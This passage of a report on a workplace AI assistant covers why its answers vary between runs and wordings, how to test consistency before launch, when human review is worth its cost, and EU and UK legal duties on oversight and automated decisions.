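Answers can also depend on earlier conversation. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), an older model, Llama 3.1, sometimes answered the same question differently depending on what came before it. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that assistants that remember users across conversations tend to bring stored personal details into answers where they are irrelevant. An Alderway employee who once asked about maternity leave might get an answer about maternity leave when asking about annual leave.

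Document permissions can make the assistant's answers differ, and these differences may be appropriate. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes workplace systems that search only the documents the current user may see. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes a stricter rule for group conversations, that the assistant may use a document only if every participant has access to it. A manager could then get a fuller answer in private than in a team chat. A restriction becomes a problem when it hides the current policy from someone and leaves them with an outdated summary.

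Finally, the system itself changes. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) compared three ways of answering questions from US company filings. One system could answer a question about the drug company Moderna's supply-chain risks when the collection held a single month of filings. After the collection grew to a year of filings, the search returned passages about other companies' supply-chain risks. An employer could have the same problem after adding a subsidiary's handbook to the assistant's files.

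| Cause | What an employer can control |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | The temperature, if the provider accepts the setting |
| Computing infrastructure | Very little, unless the employer runs the model itself |
| Wording | Not how staff phrase a question, though it can suggest questions and add common terms to documents |
| Conversation history | Whether the assistant remembers users, and whether each question starts a new conversation |
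| Document permissions | Who can open each document |
| Retrieval choices | Which documents the assistant searches and, in some products, how many searches it runs |
| Version changes | Its own instructions and documents, but only partly the provider's updates |

Running the model in-house can remove variation between replies to identical requests. Suzuki ran an openly available model, Gemma 4, with software that removes the effect of server load, and all 700 replies were identical. The software made the work 18% slower in one test. When Suzuki moved the whole system to a different type of processor, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. This setup is probably too much trouble for most employers. Staff would still phrase their questions differently, and Suzuki points out that identical replies can still be wrong.

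### Adobe's ten-run study

The most useful study of a workplace-style assistant comes from the software company Adobe. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) tested a deployed assistant that plans its own searches and answers questions about product documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each, keeping the model, documents and settings the same. Each question was paired with a page that answers it, and a run counted as a hit if the assistant retrieved that page.

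| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every-run success | Questions with a hit in all ten runs | 50.9% |
| Per-run success | Hits among all 7,390 runs | 61.5% |
| Any-run success | Questions with a hit in at least one run | 69.4% |

The assistant's failures cluster in particular questions. Over ten runs of each of the 739 questions, it found the page every time for about 376 questions and never found it for about 226. If it had a 61.5% chance on every question and the runs were independent, it would have found the page all ten times for only about six questions (0.615¹⁰, or about 0.8%), and at least once for almost all of them. Running each question once would have given a figure close to 61.5% whether the assistant found the page for the same questions every time or had a 61.5% chance on every question.

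On the remaining questions, about 137 in total, the assistant found the page in some runs but not in others. Its success rate across all runs of these questions was about 57%.

The 226 questions that failed in all ten runs, about 31% of the total, are the more serious problem. They account for roughly four-fifths of all the missed pages (30.6 of 38.5 percentage points). Someone who compared the runs without knowing the right page would not have noticed these failures. Repeating a question reveals failures that occur only in some runs, but an employer can find the consistent ones only by checking answers against a source it already knows to be right.

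The hit rate also doesn't measure how often the assistant answers correctly, because it can misread the right page or get a correct answer from another one. Gupta and colleagues compared the assistant with a simpler version that searches only once, and the two found the right page at almost the same rate. An AI judge scored the simpler version much lower for completeness (74.4% against 97.0%) but higher for support in the retrieved documents (95.7% against 82.9%). Scores for factual correctness were close, at 82.8% for the simpler version and 80.9% for the assistant.

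#### Where the runs diverged

Running a question ten times gives 45 pairs of answers, and the study had 33,255 pairs in total. An AI judge classified 8,092 of them, about 24%, as giving different answers. Gupta and colleagues then looked for the first step at which the two runs in a pair behaved differently.

| First difference between the two runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Searches: their number, type or content | 3,555 | 43.9% |
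| Final text only, after the same searches | 1,454 | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 1,374 | 17.0% |
| One run took more steps | 990 | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 476 | 5.9% |
| Other | 243 | 3.0% |

In 1,623 pairs of runs (20.1%), the first difference was the number of searches that the assistant launched together in the first round. On a question about administrative reporting in one product, for example, one run started with four searches and another with three. A developer could keep that number constant, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested whether doing so makes answers more consistent. The first difference between two runs isn't necessarily the reason their answers differ, and the shares also depend on how much two searches had to differ for the researchers to count them as different.

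The 1,454 pairs that differed only in their final text are the most worrying, because a log of the searches would show nothing unusual. The AI judge found that 840 differed in completeness, 429 were ambiguous, and 185 had answers that contradicted each other on a matter of fact. In one pair, the first answer said users can't reset a production sandbox (a type of isolated workspace), and the second said they can, with caution.

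These 185 pairs could all come from just eight questions, because ten answers to one question produce 25 contradictory pairs if they split evenly between "yes" and "no". However, Gupta and colleagues sorted only this group of pairs in this way. The count leaves out contradictions among the other 6,638 pairs, so the total is probably higher.

The AI judge adds more uncertainty. It was GPT-4o, now an old model, and Gupta and colleagues did not check its decisions against human ones. An AI judge's decisions can also change between identical runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of a judge's results on individual items changed in an identical rerun. That judge was choosing between answers from two closely matched models, which is probably harder than spotting a contradiction. Still, the figure of 185 is best read as proof that contradictions happen and a rough guide to how often.

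### Reworded and repeated questions

Adobe's runs used identical wording, but colleagues seldom phrase a question the same way. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and are all now old, answered without searching any documents. On a set of factual questions, GPT-4.1's result changed with the wording for 29.7% of questions, for example from a correct answer to a wrong one. The gains and losses cancelled out, so its accuracy was almost the same with the original wording (38.3%) as when scored by its most common result across the different wordings (38.4%).

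Newer models show the same pattern when the request changes in other ways. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked models whether a contract supported a statement. When they sent Claude Sonnet 5 an identical request 12 times, it gave the same answer every time for 29 of 30 statements. When they varied the request by showing the statement alone or with 16 others, and by changing which answers they asked for and in what order, that number fell to 23, even though average accuracy rose slightly, from 82.5% to 85.3%.

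An employer that chose a model for its consistency could make a poor choice, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In an earlier round of the same study, GPT-6 Astra gave one answer all 12 times for 28 of the 30 statements, but six of those 28 answers were wrong. Sonnet 5 was consistent on only 25 statements, but just one of its consistent answers was wrong. Thirty statements are too few to rank the two models.

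Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 hard legal questions from US appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed. They asked each of three models every question 20 times at temperature 0, and counted a question as unstable for a model if its answers didn't all favour the same party.

| Model | Unstable questions |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% |
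| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% |

OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions. All four models are now well out of date, so the percentages don't describe current models. Suzuki's results show that newer models still reverse their verdicts on identical requests, but the two tasks are too different to show whether newer models are more stable.

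A legal expert read some of the opposing answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed because the models gave the arguments different weight. Some workplace rules also allow more than one sound answer. If Alderway's policy allows "reasonable" time off after a bereavement, the assistant might suggest three days to one employee and five to another, and both answers would be defensible. The content owner has to decide what the rule means, so better software won't settle the difference. But if the policy states a number of days and the assistant gives two different figures, at least one is wrong.

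### A consistency test before launch

Alderway can test its assistant with 100 questions. Alderway should choose them at random from the assistant's logs, or from helpdesk requests if the assistant is new, so that common questions appear about as often as they do in daily work. Rare questions for which a wrong answer would have serious consequences need their own set and separate results. For each question, the content owner writes down the correct answer, the page that supports it and the detail that would change what an employee does.

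Employees who don't work in the relevant department then write five paraphrases of each question. They can follow the instructions in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), which are to imagine asking a chatbot, vary the style and keep the meaning close enough that the original answer still fits. People who don't know the official term are especially helpful because they will ask about "time off for my dad's funeral" when the policy term is "compassionate leave". The content owner should remove any paraphrase that changes the question, such as one that asks how much leave an employee can carry over instead of how much they get.

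The team should test the assistant on the same service and with the same settings that staff will use, because the same model can behave differently under others. Suzuki found that Claude Haiku 4.5 varied the passages it cited on 11 of 70 requests through Anthropic's service but on only one through Amazon's. The team should also spread the runs over at least two days. Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts were the same in all five runs within each day, but one or two differed between the days.

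| Part of the test | Calculation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, repeated | 100 questions × 10 runs | 1,000 |
| Paraphrases | 100 questions × 5 paraphrases × 2 runs | 1,000 |
| Different accounts | 20 questions × 4 accounts × 5 runs | 400 |
| After an earlier conversation | 20 questions × 5 runs | 100 |
| Total | | 2,500 |

The team should ask each question in the first three parts in a new conversation. The first two parts have the same number of runs so that the team can separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation. If a question gets conflicting answers in both parts, wording may not be the cause.

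The four accounts might belong to a manager, an office worker, a warehouse worker and a contractor. The content owner decides beforehand which of them should get different answers. For each answer, the team should keep the records that *AGL-1* (2026) recommends, including who asked, which documents the system allowed or refused, and which version of each document it used. If the contractor gets last year's expenses limit, the team can tell from these records whether the system blocked the current policy or the search missed it.

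Experts should score what an answer means and ignore its wording. Adobe's repeated answers scored 0.90 for similarity in meaning but only 0.49 in wording, so a program that looked for identical text would flag far too many answers as different. For each answer, the expert records whether the deciding detail is right, wrong or missing, whether anything else would mislead the employee, and whether the assistant abstained.

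At a minute each, 2,500 answers would take about 42 hours to score. Software can do some of the scoring. Amin's scoring program checked whether each answer named the right companies, avoided names that would reveal a known mistake and, where relevant, cited a correct source. Rules like these miss mistakes nobody anticipated, so experts should read every answer the program rejects and a random sample of those it passes. If Alderway uses an AI judge, experts should first score about 200 answers themselves and check how often its scores match theirs.

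Suppose the ten runs of the original wording produce these results:

| Alderway's result | Questions | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in every run | 91 | 910 of 910 |
| Correct in some runs | 5 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct in no run | 4 | 0 of 40 |
| Total | 100 | 950 of 1,000 |

The assistant answers correctly in 95% of runs, which matches Alderway's assumed error rate of 5%. It answers 91% of questions correctly on every run and 96% on at least one run. Four questions account for 40 of the 50 wrong answers. If the same pattern holds in daily work, about 400 of the 500 wrong answers each week will be given to everyone who asks the same question. Correcting a few pages or search settings might remove most of these. The other 100 will come from questions on which colleagues may get conflicting answers, and Alderway will need a way to settle those conflicts when staff report them.

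These figures are rough because, with only 100 questions, the true share that always fails could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Ten runs can also miss an occasional error. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in ten, it still has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of answering correctly in all ten runs. Ten correct runs are therefore weak reassurance for a question where a single wrong answer would do serious harm.

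### Retesting after a change

Alderway should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the search settings, the permissions or a large part of the document collection. Small edits can matter. When Amin added one sentence to the description of a database, results changed in three of the four categories of question. One system also began to answer certain difficult questions it had previously declined, sometimes with confident falsehoods. Counting only the questions that got a reply would have made this look like an improvement.

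The team should compare results question by question, because the average can stay at 95% even when some answers have become wrong and others have become right. It should also run each question several times both before and after the change. A drop from eight correct runs to six may be due to chance, but a drop from ten to none almost certainly isn't.

Providers can also update a model without telling the employer. For this reason, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) records the model version and test date with its results. Alderway can do the same and run 20 of its questions every week to check for unexpected changes. It should also withhold some questions from the developers, who might otherwise improve the assistant's answers to the test without improving its answers to staff. The test covers only questions that somebody thought to include, so Alderway will still have to audit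 answers in live use.

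## Choosing which work a person must review or decide

Alderway can correct the pages behind the questions its assistant always gets wrong, but new errors will keep appearing among the 10,000 answers staff use each week. Reviewing every answer at £5 each would cost £50,000 a week, so Alderway has to decide which answers a reviewer should see, which staff can use without review, and which questions the assistant shouldn't settle.

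### When a review is worth its cost

A review prevents a loss only if the answer is wrong and the reviewer notices. It is worth its cost when:

chance of error × chance that the review catches it × loss avoided > cost of the review

The second term is the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that a review detects. With a 5% error rate and a 50% catch rate, one review in 40 prevents an error (0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025). Forty reviews at £5 cost £200, so review saves money only if an error costs more than £200. A wrong answer about booking a meeting room won't cost that much, but a wrong notice date in a supplier's contract could.

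*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads financial documents, derives an equivalent rule. Review is better than immediate acceptance when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that the answer is right, r is the chance that it is wrong after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. For Alderway, r is 2.5% and c is £5. If L is £200, the threshold is 1 − 0.025 − 5/200, or 95%. The assistant's accuracy is also 95%, so review breaks even.

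The result depends heavily on the catch rate, which is often a guess. If reviewers catch only 10% of errors, the break-even loss rises from £200 to £1,000. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in businesses, recalculated its results under different assumptions about reviewers. Under a more generous assumption, the system could accept more cases without review, but those cases were less reliable.

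### False alarms and delay

A false alarm is a correct answer that a reviewer rejects or escalates as wrong. Suppose Alderway's reviewers reject or escalate 10% of correct answers, and each false alarm takes £20 of a specialist's time. Since 95% of answers are correct, false alarms add £1.90 to the average cost of a review (0.95 × 0.1 × £20). If the employee also loses £3 of working time waiting for the reviewer, the break-even loss almost doubles.

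| Costs included | Cost per review | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | £5.00 | £200 |
| Reviewer's time and false alarms | £6.90 | £276 |
| Reviewer's time, false alarms and delay | £9.90 | £396 |

In 1,000 reviews, these reviewers would catch 25 errors and raise 95 false alarms. The harm from a delay also depends on the question. An employee planning next summer's leave can wait a day, but a supervisor who needs to know whether a driver may start a shift cannot.

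A false alarm does more damage if the reviewer replaces the correct answer with a wrong one. Reviewing 1,000 answers removes 25 errors, so reviewers who change more than 25 of the 950 correct answers (2.6%) to wrong ones add more errors than they remove. The review is then not justified, however large the loss from an error. In Alderway's staff test, employees rejected 5% of correct replies. Reviewers who did the same and substituted a wrong answer each time would add about 48 errors.

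### Harms that the formula leaves out

The loss in the formula should include harm to other people, because employers tend to count only the losses that appear in their own accounts. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, estimated the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. That estimate would leave out the harm a wrong decision does to customers who stay. If the assistant gives an Alderway manager the wrong rule about adjustments for a disabled job applicant, the applicant may lose the job at little cost to Alderway.

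An average also doesn't show whether anyone can undo the harm. Payroll can correct an underpayment next month, but nobody can recall a medical record once it has gone to the wrong person. The formula doesn't account for rights either, since an employee has a right to a fair hearing even if it costs more than it saves.

The formula can also undervalue reviews when small errors share a cause. Suppose 300 employees rely on a page about mileage rates, and each would lose £2 if it were wrong. Reviewing one employee's answer is worth 5p (0.05 × 0.5 × £2) and costs £5, so under the formula none of the 300 answers would be reviewed. But a wrong page would cost the employees £600 in total, so reviewing the page once is worth £15 (0.05 × 0.5 × £600). Alderway should therefore group answers by the page they rely on before it applies the formula.

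### Risk tiers

Because of these omissions, an employer needs some fixed categories as well as a formula. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes five classes of error, ranging from cosmetic to critical for safety, compliance or the law. An error's class depends on how someone will use the information. A wrong date in a search index is a moderate error, but the same error is critical if the date sets a filing deadline.

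The framework also sets a separate limit for each critical type of error, because a good average can hide a serious weakness. A system that reads every supplier's name and address correctly but gets the account numbers wrong could still score well overall. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes a particular error less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 2,995 independent cases without that error. Alderway's 100 test questions can't provide that assurance, so a good result on them doesn't justify exempting its most serious answers from review.

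Nobody has yet tested the framework in practice, but Alderway could adapt it like this:

| Tier | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wording of a meeting invitation | The employee checks it |
| Correctable | An expenses limit | A reviewer checks it if it ranks high enough |
| Serious | A change to a supplier's bank details | A reviewer checks it every time, before use |
| Reserved | Whether to dismiss an employee | A person decides, and the assistant only supplies information |

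### Decisions that need discretion or authority

A reviewer can settle a factual question, such as how many days of bereavement leave the policy gives, by finding the right document. But if a grieving employee asks for two extra days, a manager with the authority to grant them has to weigh the circumstances and decide. Even if the assistant could predict the manager's decision perfectly, its prediction wouldn't authorize the leave.

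Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gives another reason to reserve some decisions for people. The person who signs an investment decision or a legal clearance answers for it, while the model faces no consequences. The law also requires a human decision in some cases.

Many requests mix the two kinds of question. If a manager asks whether to extend someone's probation, the assistant can state the maximum length and the notice required, but the manager should decide whether to extend it. Reserving a decision for a person doesn't guarantee that it will be a good one. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges often override algorithms' recommendations, and that some judges do better than the algorithm and others do worse. The case for human authority rests on accountability and people's right to have someone consider their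 circumstances, as well as on accuracy.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

For factual questions, software can select which cases to send to a person. The classic method is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for systems that sort items into categories. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining to answer, so the system should answer only when its best option has more than an 80% chance of being right.

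The reasoning is close to that of the review rule. Suppose an error costs £100 and sending a question to a specialist costs £20. At 70% confidence, the expected loss from answering is £30, so the assistant should refer the question. At 90% it is £10, so the assistant should answer. The threshold is 1 − 20/100, or 80%. The threshold should vary by topic because the costs do. If an error costs £1,000, the threshold rises to 98%.

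Chow's rule assumes that the system's probability estimates are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong. The rule also assigns the same penalty to every referral, whoever receives the case. If Alderway's payroll officer gets 60% of unusual tax questions right and the assistant gets 70%, sending those questions to the officer adds cost and errors.

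Learning to defer addresses that weakness. Developers train a referral rule on past cases that show where the model and the person were each right. The rule then sends a case to the person when the expected cost of the model's error is greater than that of the person's error plus their time. Some versions train the model and the referral rule together. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) considers it impractical to adapt a very large model to a particular human expert when the employer uses the model through a supplier's service. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a two-stage alternative that trains only the referral rule and leaves the model unchanged.

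Even the two-stage version needs records of many cases, each with the assistant's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. Reviewers' reliability also changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that most of this research treats reliability as fixed, although people get tired and have biases. Its method adjusts referrals based on the expert's recent results. A new assistant won't have enough records for any of these methods, so Alderway should start with tiers and a simple ranking.

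A system trained to refer cases to people can find the difficult ones. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) tested one that labels e-commerce data and refers ambiguous items. It referred 21.7% of all items. The basic model would have labelled only 39.7% of the referred items correctly, compared with 68.0% of all items, so they contained roughly 41% of its errors.

### Whether a model's confidence is reliable enough

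A model can include a confidence score with its answer, or software can calculate one from the probabilities the model gives to different answers. Chow's rule needs these scores to be accurate, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A ranked queue only needs wrong answers to tend to score lower than right ones.

Recent results on whether stated confidence matches accuracy are mixed, even for a single model. Sánchez asked six companies' models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5's answers with at least 90% confidence averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. But *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated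 portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy at spotting AI-generated faces. An employer therefore can't assume that a model's confidence will be accurate on one task because it was accurate on another.

In Sánchez's full folder, which included irrelevant documents, the models stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers. The grading software had marked some correct answers as wrong, and a provisional rescoring lowered that share to about half. Either figure is too high for an employer to let confident answers skip review when an error would be serious.

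Even models designed to give probabilities can be overconfident. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. On the median task, labels with at least 90% confidence were right only 81.5% of the time. Adjusting confidence scores against known answers can help. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 to 27 percentage points for the confidence that four models stated, and 3 to 11 points for an adjusted score. But an adjustment based on HR questions may not work for procurement. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites evidence that raw confidence can become unreliable when the type of question changes.

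Confidence is more useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol estimate its chances of resolving open problems in mathematics. Given one problem that it resolved and one that it didn't, there was a 71% chance that it had given the resolved one a higher estimate, compared with 50% for guessing.

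In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three small models answer questions about company filings, then ranked their answers by several signals of likely error. Reviewing the 10% ranked most likely to be wrong would have covered 18% to 27% of the errors, depending on the model and the signal, compared with 10% for random selection. The models got 30% to 40% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have put only a quarter to a third of the errors in that 10%.

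The same signals were much worse at finding confident mistakes. Wang repeated each question eight times and called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers to one set of questions were wrong. With enough reviewers to check 20% of all answers, ranking answers by the model's output probabilities or its own true-or-false check covered only 7% to 25% of these confident errors, compared with about 20% for random selection. Classifiers based on the model's internal calculations covered 26% to 40%, but an employer can use them only if it runs the model itself.

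About 400 of Alderway's 500 weekly errors come from questions that the assistant gets wrong every time, and a score based on repeated answers would rate those errors as safe. Alderway should add other warning signs, such as an old source page, a missing citation or a topic on which the assistant did badly in testing.

Another option is to ask a second model. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested models on choosing what a US court had cited a case for. Demir removed the correct option from 31% of the items, making "none of these" the right response. Six language models still chose a wrong option in 38% to 86% of those items. Accepting the best model's answer only when a decision model agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%.

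Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does. When Demir counted a wrong citation and an unnecessary review as equally bad, a decision model alone did nearly as well as anything else. When a wrong citation counted as ten times worse than an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Sánchez and Spiro both found that different companies' models tended to fail on the same questions.

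### Whether adding a person improves the result

The main objection to human review is that people may make the results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison across tasks.

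*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The average loss may also have depended on when the studies were done, because *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

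The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and combine new studies, and its October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Excluding outlying experiments reduced that shortfall to 0.20. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

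Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure should avoid much of this loss, but the gains so far are small. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was on average 19 percentage points more accurate than people, and routing its low-confidence items to them improved on the AI alone by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) includes a dataset on which the better AI model scored 53.4% and no combination of human and AI answers beat it. Picking the correct answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would have scored 70.4%. People were therefore right on some items that the AI got wrong, but the routing methods couldn't identify those items.

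Some newer evidence favours adding a person. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with a language model's help did about 10% better than either people or the model alone. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases. Those who worked with an AI system averaged 82% when they gave an opinion first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians who used it could be due to chance.

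The value of reviewing a workplace assistant's answers depends mainly on what the reviewer knows that the assistant doesn't. A benefits specialist who has heard that a policy changed yesterday can correct an answer that looks sound. A reviewer with the same documents as the assistant, less time and no specialist knowledge is more likely to add errors. Alderway should therefore compare its reviewers' accuracy with the assistant's on the kinds of answer they will review.

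### Alderway's 1,000 reviews

Suppose Alderway can review 10% of its answers, or 1,000 a week. Staff already notice 200 of the 500 wrong answers, which leaves 300 for reviewers to find. A random 10% would contain 30 of them. Alderway assumes that the riskiest 10% would contain 120.

| Per week | Riskiest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Remaining errors among them | 120 | 30 |
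| Errors caught, at a 50% catch rate | 60 | 15 |
| Errors still in use | 240 | 285 |
| Reviewers' time per error caught | £83 | £333 |
| Same, with false alarms and delay | £163 | £663 |

The last two rows are also break-even losses. Random review costs £333 per error caught, instead of the earlier £200, because only 3% of answers contain an error that staff have missed.

The figure of 120 may be optimistic, because it requires the riskiest answers to be wrong four times as often as average. In Wang's study, the most suspicious 10% were wrong about two to three times as often as average, although the high error rates there limited how large that multiple could be. If Alderway's ranking only doubles the rate, reviewers will see 60 remaining errors and catch 30, at £167 each. Alderway can measure the actual multiple by having experts check random samples from inside and outside the riskiest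 10%.

Answers in the serious tier should get their share of the 1,000 reviews first. Alderway can rank the rest by the value of reviewing them, which is the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer would catch the error and by the cost of the error. Suppose an answer about a contract has a 40% chance of being wrong, but a general reviewer would catch only 10% of such errors. An answer about expenses has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer would catch 80% of those errors by opening the policy. If either mistake would cost £50, reviewing the contract answer is worth £2 and reviewing the expenses answer is worth £8.

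Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, using 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value selected almost the same number of wrong answers. But the available evidence could correct about 102 of the errors selected by value, compared with 43 of those selected by risk. The researchers planted the errors and used no human reviewers, so the gain in an office could be smaller. Ranking by value also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many were hard to correct. At Alderway, the contract question should go to someone who can answer it, even though it isn't worth a general reviewer's time.

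A good ranking also lets reviewers make more mistakes before review stops helping. If they catch 60 errors among the 1,000 riskiest answers, review still reduces total errors as long as they make fewer than 60 of the 880 correct answers wrong, or 6.8%. If the 1,000 answers are chosen at random, reviewers catch 15 errors, so making 1.5% of the correct answers wrong would cancel the benefit.

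## What the law requires and who answers for errors

Alderway uses its ranking to send reviewers the answers most worth reviewing. But the law requires a person to be involved in some decisions, whatever the review costs. Most of these are decisions about people, such as whether to hire or pay someone. Suppose Alderway is a British company with offices in Ireland and California. It may then have to follow the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's version of the GDPR, and California's regulations on automated decisions.

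### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The Act divides those duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 governs how the provider designs the system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article names explicitly.

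The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

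Neither Article applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers chose fixed dates that don't depend on technical standards being ready, so employers shouldn't plan for another delay. The standards are late. The only one published so far for high-risk systems concerns quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

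#### Why most internal question-answering is not high-risk

An assistant that tells employees how to claim expenses is not high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Employment* places a similar system, which answers new employees' common questions about company policies and training, outside the recruitment category. The Commission adds that such a system may fall into a second employment category if it affects the terms of someone's work, feeds into performance evaluations or monitors workers.

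Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use under Annex III of the Act. An Alderway manager who uploads 80 CVs to the assistant and asks for the best five is using it for this purpose, even though the same software also answers questions about expenses. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties as well. A recruitment team's regular use of the assistant to rank applicants could amount to such a change, though one manager's unauthorised experiment may not.

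Alderway's monitoring could also make its assistant high-risk. Alderway logs questions and whether employees open the sources, which helps it find bad pages and weak checking habits. If it used an AI system to score each employee's diligence from those logs, it would be evaluating workers' behaviour. The Commission classes a law firm's system as high-risk when it scores associates on billing hours and responsiveness to emails, then allocates work by score.

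A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the Commission looks at whether the AI meaningfully shapes who gets a job, for example by producing a shortlist. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, such as scheduling interviews, but never a system that profiles people. The final guidelines had not appeared by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500, so borderline cases remain uncertain.

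Some duties apply even if an assistant is not high-risk. Employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the July amendment they need not guarantee any particular level. Providers must usually tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists internal assistants for properly trained staff as an exception. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that "It is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis, so Alderway should also write down why it considers its assistant outside the high-risk category and which uses would change that.

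### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing, whatever software is used, and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

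In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice limited how far an employer can avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

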